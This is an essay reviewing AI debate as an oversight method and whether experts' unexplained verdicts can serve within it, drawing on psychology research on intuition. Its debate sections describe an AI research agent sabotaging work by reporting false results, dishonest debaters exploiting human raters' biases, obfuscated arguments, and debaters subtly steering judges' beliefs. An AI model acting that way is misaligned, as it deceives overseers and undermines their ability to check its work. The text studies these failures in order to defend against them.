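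Mercier and Sperber's most striking evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other." The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About 10% of people get it right alone, but about 80% did after working in groups. In transcripts of the group discussions, most people changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong, which suggests that they weren't just deferring to the cleverest member.

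Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested the theory by tricking people into assessing their own arguments. They asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain each answer. Participants then saw the problems again, with their earlier answers and what looked like another participant's answer and explanation, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers secretly swapped the two, presenting each participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's.

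About half the participants (53%) later said they had noticed. Among the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% for right ones. A second experiment gave people an extra look at the problems beforehand to rule out the effect of practice. The overall rate of rejection was similar, at 58%.

The share of right answers on the swapped problem also rose, from 41% to 62%, but the swap alone could account for most of that rise. The researchers told everyone who had answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, and told those who had answered rightly that they had given a wrong one. If everyone had kept the answer they believed was theirs, about 59% would have ended up right. The better evidence is that people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, though they also rejected about four in ten of their own arguments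 for the right answer.

Status may also matter less once people have an argument in front of them. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report a preliminary test in which participants read equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source didn't seem to affect their ratings of the arguments.

The main criticism is that these successes come mostly from problems whose answers people can demonstrate. Once someone explains the 7 card, anybody can see that it matters. The tacit qualities that worry critics are extremely hard to demonstrate. Mercier does report that discussion also helps with tasks whose answers are less clear, including medical diagnosis, forecasting and detecting lies. But on those tasks, groups improved on people working alone by roughly 30% at most, compared with an eightfold improvement on the card puzzle.

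Mercier says that discussion works only if the participants share some incentives, such as a common interest in being right, but debaters in a zero-sum AI debate share none. People also assess arguments carefully mainly when they disagree with the conclusion. A manager who already likes fast software may accept a weak argument for the faster design without checking it closely.

Mercier and Sperber's theory even predicts some of the loss that critics fear. They say reasoning pushes people towards decisions that are easy to justify, which aren't always the best ones. In one of Mercier's examples, shoppers often buy the device with more features because they find it hard to justify choosing a simpler one at the same price. The device they buy is harder to use and leaves them less satisfied. The manager who picks the payment service with the better measurements may be making the same mistake.

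### Work unlike anything before

A radiologist learns to judge X-rays by looking at thousands of them, and the architect learns to judge systems by working with ones that people built and repaired. Comparisons of experts with statistical formulas raise doubts about such judgment even in familiar cases, and AI systems may produce work unlike anything the expert has seen. She may then feel just as certain of her verdict but have little basis for it.

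Suppose an AI proposes a payment service in which another AI rewrites the whole program whenever the rules change. The architect immediately dislikes the design, because in her experience a program with no stable parts is very hard to maintain. A debater replies that such programs are hard to maintain because people have to find and edit every affected part, which nobody will have to do here. It shows the manager a record of twenty rule changes, each of which took under an hour and passed every test. The manager can follow this argument even though neither he nor the architect has ever seen such a system. Irving and Askell base much of their hope for debate on this ability. They think a strong enough judge could follow arguments that the judge could never have devised, by checking that they are self-consistent and agree with facts the judge can verify.

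But experience still limits how well people can judge arguments. Mercier and Sperber hold that every argument finally depends on an intuition that the conclusion follows from the premises. Most people find "I think, therefore I am" convincing at once, yet philosophers still disagree about whether it is a good argument and why. In the payment case, the manager has to accept that a change which passes every test is safe. Whether he is right to accept this depends on what the tests leave out, and any sense he has of that comes from experience with ordinary software.

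Some of these intuitions probably apply across more fields than others. People can spot a contradiction in almost any subject, which is how a judge could follow the argument about free functors without knowing what they were. Judging whether a piece of evidence is enough seems to depend much more on the field. Barnes similarly said that she wouldn't know what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looks like.

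There is little direct evidence either way. Irving and Askell describe an informal trial in which two experts debated whether P and BPP, two classes of problems in theoretical computer science, are probably equal. The layperson present chose the lying debater because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't realise this and so never corrected it. For the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout. Irving and Askell say that expertise often fails to carry over between fields, but that skill at assessing arguments might. They regard this as an open question, and say that without such transfer they would have little confidence in debates between highly capable AIs.

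Even if the judge's intuitions are unreliable in strange cases, argument has the advantage of making assumptions explicit. The debater defending the rewritten program has to state that passing the tests shows a change is safe, and the opponent can then ask what the tests would miss. If the architect's unease depends on an assumption that no longer holds, such as that people will edit the code, she may not know she is making it.

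## The case for using unexplained verdicts inside arguments

A judge who keeps asking "why?" will eventually reach a statement that somebody accepts without a further reason. So supervisors may be able to combine arguments with unexplained verdicts. Debaters could argue about which questions matter to a decision, and a person with the right experience could settle some of those questions without explaining their answers.

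This middle position depends on finding questions that are narrow enough to limit the expert's power but still let her use what she knows.

### Where the holiday debate stops

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an alternative to the argument about passports in the debate over Alaska and Bali. The debater for Alaska objects that Bali is far too hot, and the debater for Bali replies, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The debater for Alaska then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, but loses when the debater for Bali points out that it's January.

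The judge can check the month on a calendar. To check the claim about heat and cold, she only has to consult her own feelings. Her preference counts even though nobody asks her to justify it and she might not be able to. The debate has also isolated the preference, so she doesn't have to weigh it against flights and jet lag at the same time. "Do you prefer too hot to too cold?" is a leaf question, which means her answer ends that line of argument.

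The traveller has unusual authority because the question is about her own tastes, though she might still misjudge how she would feel in Bali if she has only experienced dry heat. The architect's verdict on the payment service is harder to use because the manager would be relying on someone else's forecast of how a system will behave.

Suppose the debater for the slower design argues that the company will soon start selling in four new countries, each with its own currency and tax rules, so the cost of changes matters more than speed. The opponent replies that slow payments lose customers. The manager can look up the expansion plan and the number of customers who gave up on the payment page last year. If he decides that the cost of changes matters more, he still needs to know which design will be easier to change when the company enters a new country. The architect tells him it will be the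 slower one, but gives no reason.

Her verdict now counts, but only as an answer to that question. If the company cancelled its expansion, the manager could see that her verdict mattered less, even though he knows nothing about software architecture. But she could be wrong or prejudiced about that question too, so he still needs some reason to trust her.

### Human judgment as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a mathematical version of this idea. It models human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. The proofs don't depend on how the oracle works, so an architect who can't explain her answers is as useful as one who can, as long as her answers are equally good.

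In the simplest protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater carries out a long procedure and writes down every step, including those that call for human judgment. The other debater points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step and consults a person only if the step requires human judgment. The researchers prove that the number of human answers needed stays constant however long the procedure is. For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A human rater could then help train a model to write contracts by checking a small number of sentences that doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

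The proof requires two debaters. Well-known theorems show that a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but they apply to tasks with mathematically precise definitions and do not hold when the computation depends on a black box such as human judgment. Debate therefore has a theoretical advantage over a single prover for judgments that nobody can write down as a rule.

People don't always give the same answer to a question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the proof to an oracle whose answers vary randomly. This requires assuming that small changes in the answers have a limited effect on the result, so that changing the chance of a "yes" to every question by at most ε changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than Kε. The number of human answers needed then grows in proportion to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the procedure. With K = 1, the protocol as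 written needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Proofs often use generous constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

In one example, a researcher asks a model to review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. A debater who leaves out a study has to estimate the chance that a person would agree it is flawed, say 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters vote, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The raters don't have to give reasons, and the debater gains nothing by pretending that a borderline study is obviously bad. But the vote measures only what raters think, so if most of them have never learned to recognise a certain flaw, a debater wins by predicting their mistake.

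The proofs also rest on demanding assumptions. The debaters must predict human answers very accurately, because they can't ask a person about every step. People must also be able, at least in principle, to check the whole procedure by reading a complete written account of it. That account can't set out a translator's feel for a sentence as a series of steps, but it could include the translator's answer to one question about the whole sentence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how good answers to small questions can produce a good answer to a large one, but they leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

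### Arguments that survive small errors

Writing out every step of an argument takes a lot of work. Debaters can do less by splitting a claim into subclaims and pursuing one at a time, but this allows obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to stop these arguments from winning.

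One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable the subclaims are. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. This continues until a human settles the last question. The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

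When a dishonest prover supports a false claim F with "A" and "if A, then F", the estimator can assign each a 50% probability and add that they can't both be true. The prover doesn't know which is false, so it can't reliably say which probability is too high, and on average it gains almost nothing from this argument.

The drawback of this protection is that an honest prover needs a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and a debater relies on the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, a single error is enough, so ρ is 100. An early preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made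 its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

A prover that has only unstable arguments for a true answer will lose. False arguments still lose on average, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. They consider stability a natural requirement for fuzzy human judgments, since we should distrust a conclusion that depends on getting many imprecise judgments exactly right.

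Some expert judgments should pass this test. If any three of the architect's five signs of a bad design are enough, a mistake about one of them doesn't change the verdict. But if the importance of each sign depends on the others, a small error about one could reverse it. In that case, a debater could ask the architect a single question about the design instead of breaking the judgment into parts.

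Later papers by overlapping groups of researchers improve on these results. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation with about a million elementary operations, 23 bits (yes-or-no symbols) are enough. The calculation assumes all-powerful debaters and doesn't measure how hard the final judgment will be for a person.

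*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. If the opponent shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, the debater who made it loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues there. When a false claim rests on the assertion that two-thirds of the studies support it, the opponent has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim, even without knowing which ones are false. Over three such rounds, the chance of exposing the falsehood is at least 1 in 64. If each round involved 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean answering almost a million questions, but repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly be enough to expose the falsehood. Honesty is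 also each debater's best strategy on every individual question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box. If every way of splitting the claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the number of human answers needed after d rounds of splitting is at least proportional to ρᵈ. To beat this limit, a protocol would need some information about how people reach their answers. The researchers doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they think some other departure from the black-box model might help. Leaving verdicts unexplained therefore limits, at least in theory, which questions a protocol can practically settle. An architect who could reveal a little about her reasoning might make it possible to settle questions that would otherwise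 require too many of her verdicts.

### What the human answers have to be like

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses how good these answers have to be for a specific use. The paper was written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

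Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among the key assumptions. People can't judge every debate in training, so a model would simulate their judgments. The safety case therefore requires that the human answers not differ too much from reality in any systematic way, and that the simulated answers not differ too much from the human ones. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a debater can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Researchers could compare human answers with the truth in mathematics, but people who judge well there may judge badly on questions whose answers nobody can verify. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the error would have to be, and expect this to be one of the most challenging parts of the case.

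Their safety case also bars the agent from working on questions that involve value judgments, partly because they expect less systematic bias in the questions that remain. Even within AI research, they worry that "research taste", a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may be hard to defend by deductive argument, because people acquire it by seeing many examples. So debate's own developers take omission seriously. Letting experienced researchers answer some leaf questions might recover part of what the developers fear losing, but only if those researchers' taste is reliable.

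Good answers to the separate questions wouldn't be enough either. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater might define a term differently in different subclaims, and that people who see only the leaf questions could miss it. For example, in one part of the argument "easy to change" might mean that few components need editing, and in another that the work takes few hours. The architect could answer both questions correctly and still help to establish a false conclusion. Somebody needs to read enough of the argument to notice the switch.

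More recent work from the institute is less optimistic. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They also expect training to concentrate an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If so, an expert who is right about 95% of ordinary questions might be right much less often about those a trained debater steers towards her.

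A debate can also influence people in ways its verdict doesn't reveal. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can correctly show that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict about safety but may also come to believe that neglected maintenance was the cause, a claim nobody examined.

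Holland and colleagues analyse this possibility in the doubly-efficient protocol. A debater can shift each probability it reports by an amount too small for the opponent to challenge successfully. These shifts hardly affect who wins, but the information they carry about some other matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the opponent may challenge the average shift over several rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can expose a consistent shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round, but it gives the judge more work. It also doesn't address other ways of passing on information.

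The debate's influence on the expert is a particular concern for unexplained verdicts. An architect who has just read ten pages about maintenance disasters may answer the next question differently, and neither she nor the manager may realise why. She could avoid this by looking only at the two designs and the leaf question, but she might then lack context she needs, such as which countries the company plans to enter.

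### Panels, models and postponed intuition

A debater could ask a blinded panel of nine architects which of the two payment designs would be easier to extend to a new country. Each architect would judge both designs without seeing the designers' names or the measured response times. The debater would then report the vote as evidence, as the debaters in the caffeine example rely on the raters' vote. The opponent could challenge how the debater chose the architects or worded the question.

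*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests testing whether groups judge debates better than individuals, and mentions Condorcet's jury theorem. If nine architects are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 73% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, so a panel can also do worse than a single architect. But architects who trained on the same systems may share blind spots, in which case their mistakes aren't independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. A unanimous panel could therefore tell the manager little more than a single architect would.

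A debater could also cite a model of expert preferences as evidence. Suppose researchers train a reward model on thousands of architects' choices between designs, and it gives a 73% chance that an architect would prefer the slower payment service. The opponent could reply that the training examples included no payment systems, or that the model predicted poorly on designs of this size. The opponent could also show that renaming the components changes the prediction, which would suggest that the model relies on something irrelevant. The opponent could test the model on thousands of such variations, whereas an architect would soon tire of the questions.

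A model trained on architects' verdicts still reproduces their errors and adds its own, because it learns from a limited sample. Training an AI to produce designs that the model rates highly also brings back the selection problem. A sensible precaution would be to keep asking architects about a random sample of new designs and to stop using the model once its verdicts differ from theirs too often.

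The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found a different way to combine separate judgments with an overall intuition. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he describes redesigning the Israeli army's interviews of recruits in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, and these impressions were almost useless for predicting performance. Kahneman told them to ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and to score each trait before going on to the next. When the interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, he asked them to finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

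The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive judgment did about as well as the sum. Kahneman concluded that intuition adds value, but only after a disciplined assessment of each part. The result may be weaker evidence that intuition adds value than it seems, because the intuitive judgment and the sum could reflect the same information. It still suggests that an unexplained verdict is worth more when the person giving it has first considered the relevant facts one by one.

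*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), by Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, adapts this idea to business decisions such as acquisitions. Its *mediating assessments protocol* has decision-makers first list the few assessments that the choice should depend on. People then make each assessment based on facts and as independently of the others as possible. The decision-makers form an overall judgment only after seeing all the assessments, and they don't have to follow the total.

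For the payment service, the assessments might cover speed, security, running costs and the work needed to add a country. Debaters could argue about each score, and the architect would give her overall verdict last. Her verdict could then reflect a quality that nobody put on the list. But if it contradicts every score, the manager has to decide whether she has noticed something important or is ignoring the evidence.

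### Who decides when a verdict may stand

A debater with a weak case will want the argument to stop at an expert who happens to agree. But if the opponent can always demand reasons, the architect's verdict will lose its value again as soon as she fails to give them. The manager could decide whether to accept a verdict without reasons, but he doesn't know which questions architects answer well.

A better approach is to let the debaters argue about whether the expert is reliable on this question. One debater might show that in 24 of 30 earlier comparisons, the design the architect called harder to change did cost more to change. The opponent might reply that all 30 involved older kinds of systems. The manager can follow this argument without understanding the architect's reasons. He still has to judge whether the earlier cases are similar enough, but this is probably easier than judging the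 designs himself.

This approach works less well for designs like the payment service that constantly rewrites its own code, because the architect has no record with such designs. The traveller's preference for heat is a matter of taste, so it can count without a record of accurate predictions, although a record of enjoyable holidays in hot places would make the debater's claim more convincing.

Even a reliable verdict may be too broad to use in an argument, so it would help if debaters could question the expert about parts of it. They could do this without asking for reasons, by showing the architect altered versions of the design and asking for a new verdict on each. If she stops objecting once the payment rules are in a single component, the placement of those rules probably mattered to her, whether or not she knew it.

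How well this works depends on how the features combine. Suppose five features might matter, and each is either present or absent. If each one changes the expected difficulty by a fixed amount, debaters can find all the amounts by asking the architect to rate six versions, the original and one with each feature changed. If the features can interact in any way, the debaters may need ratings for all 32 combinations, or 1,024 with ten features. Some versions may also be so unrealistic that the architect's experience no longer helps.

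The formal protocols for recursive debate face the same limit. They require a rule, agreed in advance, that turns correct answers about the parts into a correct answer about the whole, such as "the majority of sound studies support it". If Sibley is right, no such rule exists for "delicate", so a debater has to ask someone with taste whether a vase is delicate, without breaking the question into parts. Debaters can still argue about whether delicacy matters for this purchase and whose judgment to trust. But if the original question is which of two poems is better, the question put to the expert may be the same one, and the method becomes little more than a preference comparison with a carefully chosen rater.

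## Whether experts know more than they can explain

An expert's unexplained verdict is worth protecting only if it tends to be right and nobody can easily replace it with reasons others can check. Psychologists have studied for decades whether expert verdicts meet these two conditions, mostly in medicine but also in hatcheries and among wine tasters.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes report that an image looked bad as soon as it appeared, before they had found anything wrong with it. *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such impressions carry information. Experienced radiologists saw each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for half a second before a white outline replaced it. They rated the case from 0 (would certainly call the patient back) to 100 (certainly normal), then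 marked on the outline where they thought the abnormality was.

The researchers measured accuracy with a statistic called d′ ("d prime"), which is zero for someone who guesses and rises as a reader gets better at telling abnormal images from normal ones. When 14 radiologists saw images of both breasts of the same woman, their average d′ was 1.14. That is equivalent to getting about 72% right if half the cases are abnormal and the reader leans towards neither answer. But the radiologists marked the right place for the abnormality only 21% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

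In a second experiment, radiologists saw one breast at a time. They did about as well as before when the breast had a lesion. They also beat chance, with a d′ of 0.59 (about 62% right), when they saw only the opposite breast of a woman with cancer, which had no visible lesion to point to. Dense tissue doesn't seem to explain this result, because other radiologists' ratings of density had almost no correlation with these verdicts. Untrained people had performed at chance in earlier work by the same group, so the ability seems to come from experience.

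Two further experiments tested where the signal came from. Blurring the fine detail removed most of it. The signal was also spread thinly across the breast. Small squares of tissue, each covering about an eighth of a breast and containing no lesion, gave a d′ of only 0.33 to 0.40, or about 57% correct. Eight independent squares like these would together give a d′ of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 (the value for one square times the square root of eight), which is close to what radiologists achieved with a whole breast.

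A debate would probably handle such a signal badly. A debater who says that a mammogram looks abnormal has to point to some region of it, and the opponent can truthfully reply that whichever region they chose is barely better evidence than chance. The architect faced the same tactic, but she could at least list her five signs of a bad design.

Radiologists may even form an impression before there are any visible signs to list. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists old mammograms that had looked normal at the time, from women whose cancer was found at a later screening, and found that they could pick up a hint of abnormality. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, confirmed the hint but called it weak, and found that unlimited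 viewing time didn't consistently give better results than half a second. According to *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, the first impression adds to what people and machines find when they inspect the image in detail. If that holds up, it comes close to showing that explicit argument leaves out something valuable, because the unexplained verdict predicts something that the stated findings don't.

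Other researchers doubt that radiologists detect cancers they can't locate. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, pointed out that a radiologist might know roughly where a lesion is and click slightly outside it, or might guess "abnormal" and happen to be right. They showed 12 experienced readers 160 mammograms, half containing a single mass, for either a quarter of a second or a full second. When readers correctly reported a mass after a quarter of a second, they clicked on it 35% of the time in fatty breasts, where masses stand out more, and 11% in dense breasts. A random click would have hit it 4.4% of the time. Many of the misses landed close to the mass, and some landed on normal tissue that looked suspicious. In dense breasts, lucky guesses were enough to explain the cases in which readers seemed to detect a mass without knowing where it was.

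Both groups may be right. Evans and colleagues included distortions of the tissue that have no definite location, whereas Carrigan and colleagues used only distinct masses. The objection also doesn't explain the result from the opposite breast, which had no mass to locate. A follow-up, *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, found that nodules irrelevant to the task affected where radiologists, but not untrained people, directed their attention in X-rays shown for 200 milliseconds. The researchers couldn't tell whether the radiologists were aware of the nodules, so an expert might have information about location and still be unable to report it.

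The critics of argument have more reason to worry about consistency. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) showed 39 readers the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, for half a second each time. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings of the same image always match and around 0 when they are unrelated. Only 13 of the 39 readers agreed with themselves at 0.6 or above, which researchers often treat as the minimum, and none reached 0.75, which counts as good. Agreement between different readers was 0.31. The group's earlier work had also found that the people who did best with a glimpse weren't necessarily the best at reading mammograms normally.

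Inconsistent readers can still be useful as a panel if they don't share blind spots. By a standard formula, if one reader's ratings have a reliability of 0.31, the average of nine readers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.8.

Even an informative impression should change a decision only slightly. About 0.3% of women who attend screening have breast cancer. If a reader with a d′ of 1.14 has a bad feeling about an image, the chance of cancer rises to about 0.75%. That might justify looking at the image for longer, but it would hardly justify a biopsy.

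### When an intuition deserves trust

Experts judging from a glimpse have no time to work through an argument, but they could still be using words in some quicker way. Studies of wine experts test this more directly. People generally remember a smell more easily if they can name it, and wine experts name smells better than novices do, so their vocabulary might explain why they also remember wines better.

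Wine experts' memory for wines doesn't seem to depend on naming their smells. In *Wine experts' recognition of wine odors is not verbally mediated*, Croijmans, Arshamian and colleagues (2021) ran one experiment in which some people named the smells and others didn't, and another in which a verbal task prevented people from naming them silently. The experts remembered wines better than novices did, but had no advantage with common smells or smells related to wine. Their memory had no relationship to how well they could name the wines, and blocking silent naming didn't hurt it. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016) reports the same pattern among 24 experts and 24 novices.

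Experts can therefore have a real skill that doesn't depend on words. But the experiments tested whether people could remember if they had smelled a wine earlier, and that question has a right answer. They don't show whether an expert is right to call a wine excellent.

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly intuition can go wrong, while Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders, had spent much of his showing how good it can be. Klein found that commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they saw no problem. When the two tried to write up their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they discovered that they agreed on most points.

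Kahneman and Klein describe skilled intuition as recognition. An expert sees something familiar and recalls the answer from memory. This can work only if the environment contains valid cues, or signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and commanders who have seen many fires can learn to notice it. Share prices are different, because if public information reliably predicted a rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Long-term political forecasting is apparently just as hopeless, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

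In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches appeared to be correct.

The physician would have been very sure of himself, which Kahneman and Klein regard as normal. People have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a mistaken one. They can also be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. An auditor who judges accounts receivable well may be poor at sensing fraud. So a supervisor has to ask whether to trust radiologists on a particular judgment, not whether to trust them in general.

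The half-second impression only partly meets these standards. The image contains valid cues, and specialists read at least 2,000 mammograms a year. But at a cancer rate of 0.3%, only about six of those women would have cancer, and a radiologist who misses one may not find out for years. This may partly explain why radiologists' impressions are so inconsistent.

Hogarth (2002) adds in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* that people often miss the most useful feedback on their decisions because they don't see the results of the option they turned down. An architect who gets her slower design built never finds out how much work the faster one would have taken to change.

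Hogarth also compares how intuitive ("tacit") and deliberate judgments fail. People making a tacit judgment use only part of the available information, even when they feel they are taking in all of it, so their judgment will be biased if that part is misleading. People judging deliberately can pick the wrong rule or make a mistake in applying it, and such mistakes become more likely as the task gets more complicated.

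His example is a shopper at a supermarket checkout who expects, from the look of the trolley, to pay about $100. The clerk puts a decimal point in the wrong place and announces a total of $2,376.53. The shopper's guess could never have produced the exact bill, but it is good enough to show that the careful calculation is badly wrong. In another example, people read a short character sketch of an intelligent, dull and unsociable student and guess that he is studying something like computer science. They forget to ask how many students take that subject or how reliable the sketch is, so a simple explicit rule would beat their intuition.

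On this account, tacit judgment deserves most weight when the expert learned it from good feedback and the explicit analysis is long and easy to get wrong. A long debate about a technical subject meets the second condition. An expert's feeling that the conclusion can't be right may then reveal an error she can't locate, just as the shopper's glance at the trolley can reveal that the total is wrong. However, a judge still has to know that the expert has a lot of experience with similar cases.

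### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success at college and reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only some of the information that the professionals had.

Later reviews have also found that formulas have an advantage, though a smaller one. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The formula did better in 63 studies and the clinician in eight, while 65 found no real difference. Statistical methods are also modestly more accurate in comparisons limited to mental health practitioners.

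If experts' unstated knowledge were generally valuable, clinicians should have beaten the formula more than eight times. They had met the patients or read the whole file, and nobody required them to give reasons. In these fields, a supervisor who followed the formula over the clinician's hunch would usually have done at least as well.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He already had the diagnoses of all 861 patients. He used regression to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and used those weights to build a formula for each clinician. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

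The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation for Goldberg's result: the clinicians were inconsistent. A person may weigh the same evidence differently on different days, while a formula always weighs it the same way. The result also means that researchers can recover a good part of an expert's policy by recording enough verdicts, without asking for reasons.

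Most of the tasks in these studies were noisy, with only weak cues available, and the formulas were often wrong too. Formulas do well on such tasks because they can pick up weak cues and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that clinicians are incompetent. They know of no case in these studies where clinicians overlooked a strong cue that the formula used, and they wouldn't expect one, since people with enough experience and quick feedback usually find strong cues.

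The comparisons also give only limited support to oversight by argument, because they tested formulas rather than arguments. None of these studies tested whether a clinician's hunch beats the verdict of a judge who has heard two people debate the case. A debater could cite a formula, and the judge could check its record. But building a formula requires a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, plenty of similar past cases, and conditions that don't change so fast that the formula goes out of date. Parole boards meet these requirements more often than people choosing between two novel designs.

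### Getting the knowledge out

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females before they spend money on feed, but day-old chicks look almost identical. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at a structure the size of a pinhead for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say they often have no idea how they decide.

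The vision scientist Irving Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a published figure of 18 chicks' genitals without seeing how the males differed from the females. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), he and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, the researchers could see that the structure bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched this, and Carlson agreed that it was the right distinction. The researchers worked out the rule from the areas Carlson circled, although some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

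Biederman and Shiffrar then showed the pictures to 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks. Half of them received a sheet, which took about a minute to read, that explained where to look and compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon. The novices averaged 60.5% on their first attempt. On the second, those who had read the sheet scored 84%, while those without it did slightly worse than before. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. The instructed novices also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.21 before the instruction.

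The professionals weren't at their best on this test. They had never worked from pictures, and with a live chick they can press on the structure and watch its shape change. The pictures also came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. If the types had appeared as often as they do in real flocks, the instructed novices would have scored about 90% and the professionals about 84%. At work, the professionals' best accuracy averaged 99.4%.

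The gap between 90% and 99.4% accuracy was worth a lot of money. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a worker who is right 90% of the time loses $2.60 on every hundred chicks, and one who is right 99.4% of the time earns about 78 cents. Anyone below about 97% loses money. The professionals said they needed only two or three months to reach 95%, then several years to learn the very rare types.

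So a rule that captures most of a skill can still leave out most of its value. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that sexers match the rare types to remembered examples, because those types don't show the usual contrast. They suggested that an album of labelled pictures would speed up learning. A debater could also use such an album to compare a disputed chick with similar ones whose sex is known.

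Some skills depend on cues that nobody has collected in a figure. To find the cues behind experts' decisions, researchers use *cognitive task analysis*, a family of semi-structured interviews developed by Klein and others. Interviewers assume that people often can't explain their decisions accurately, so they ask about particular incidents and work out the cues from the answers.

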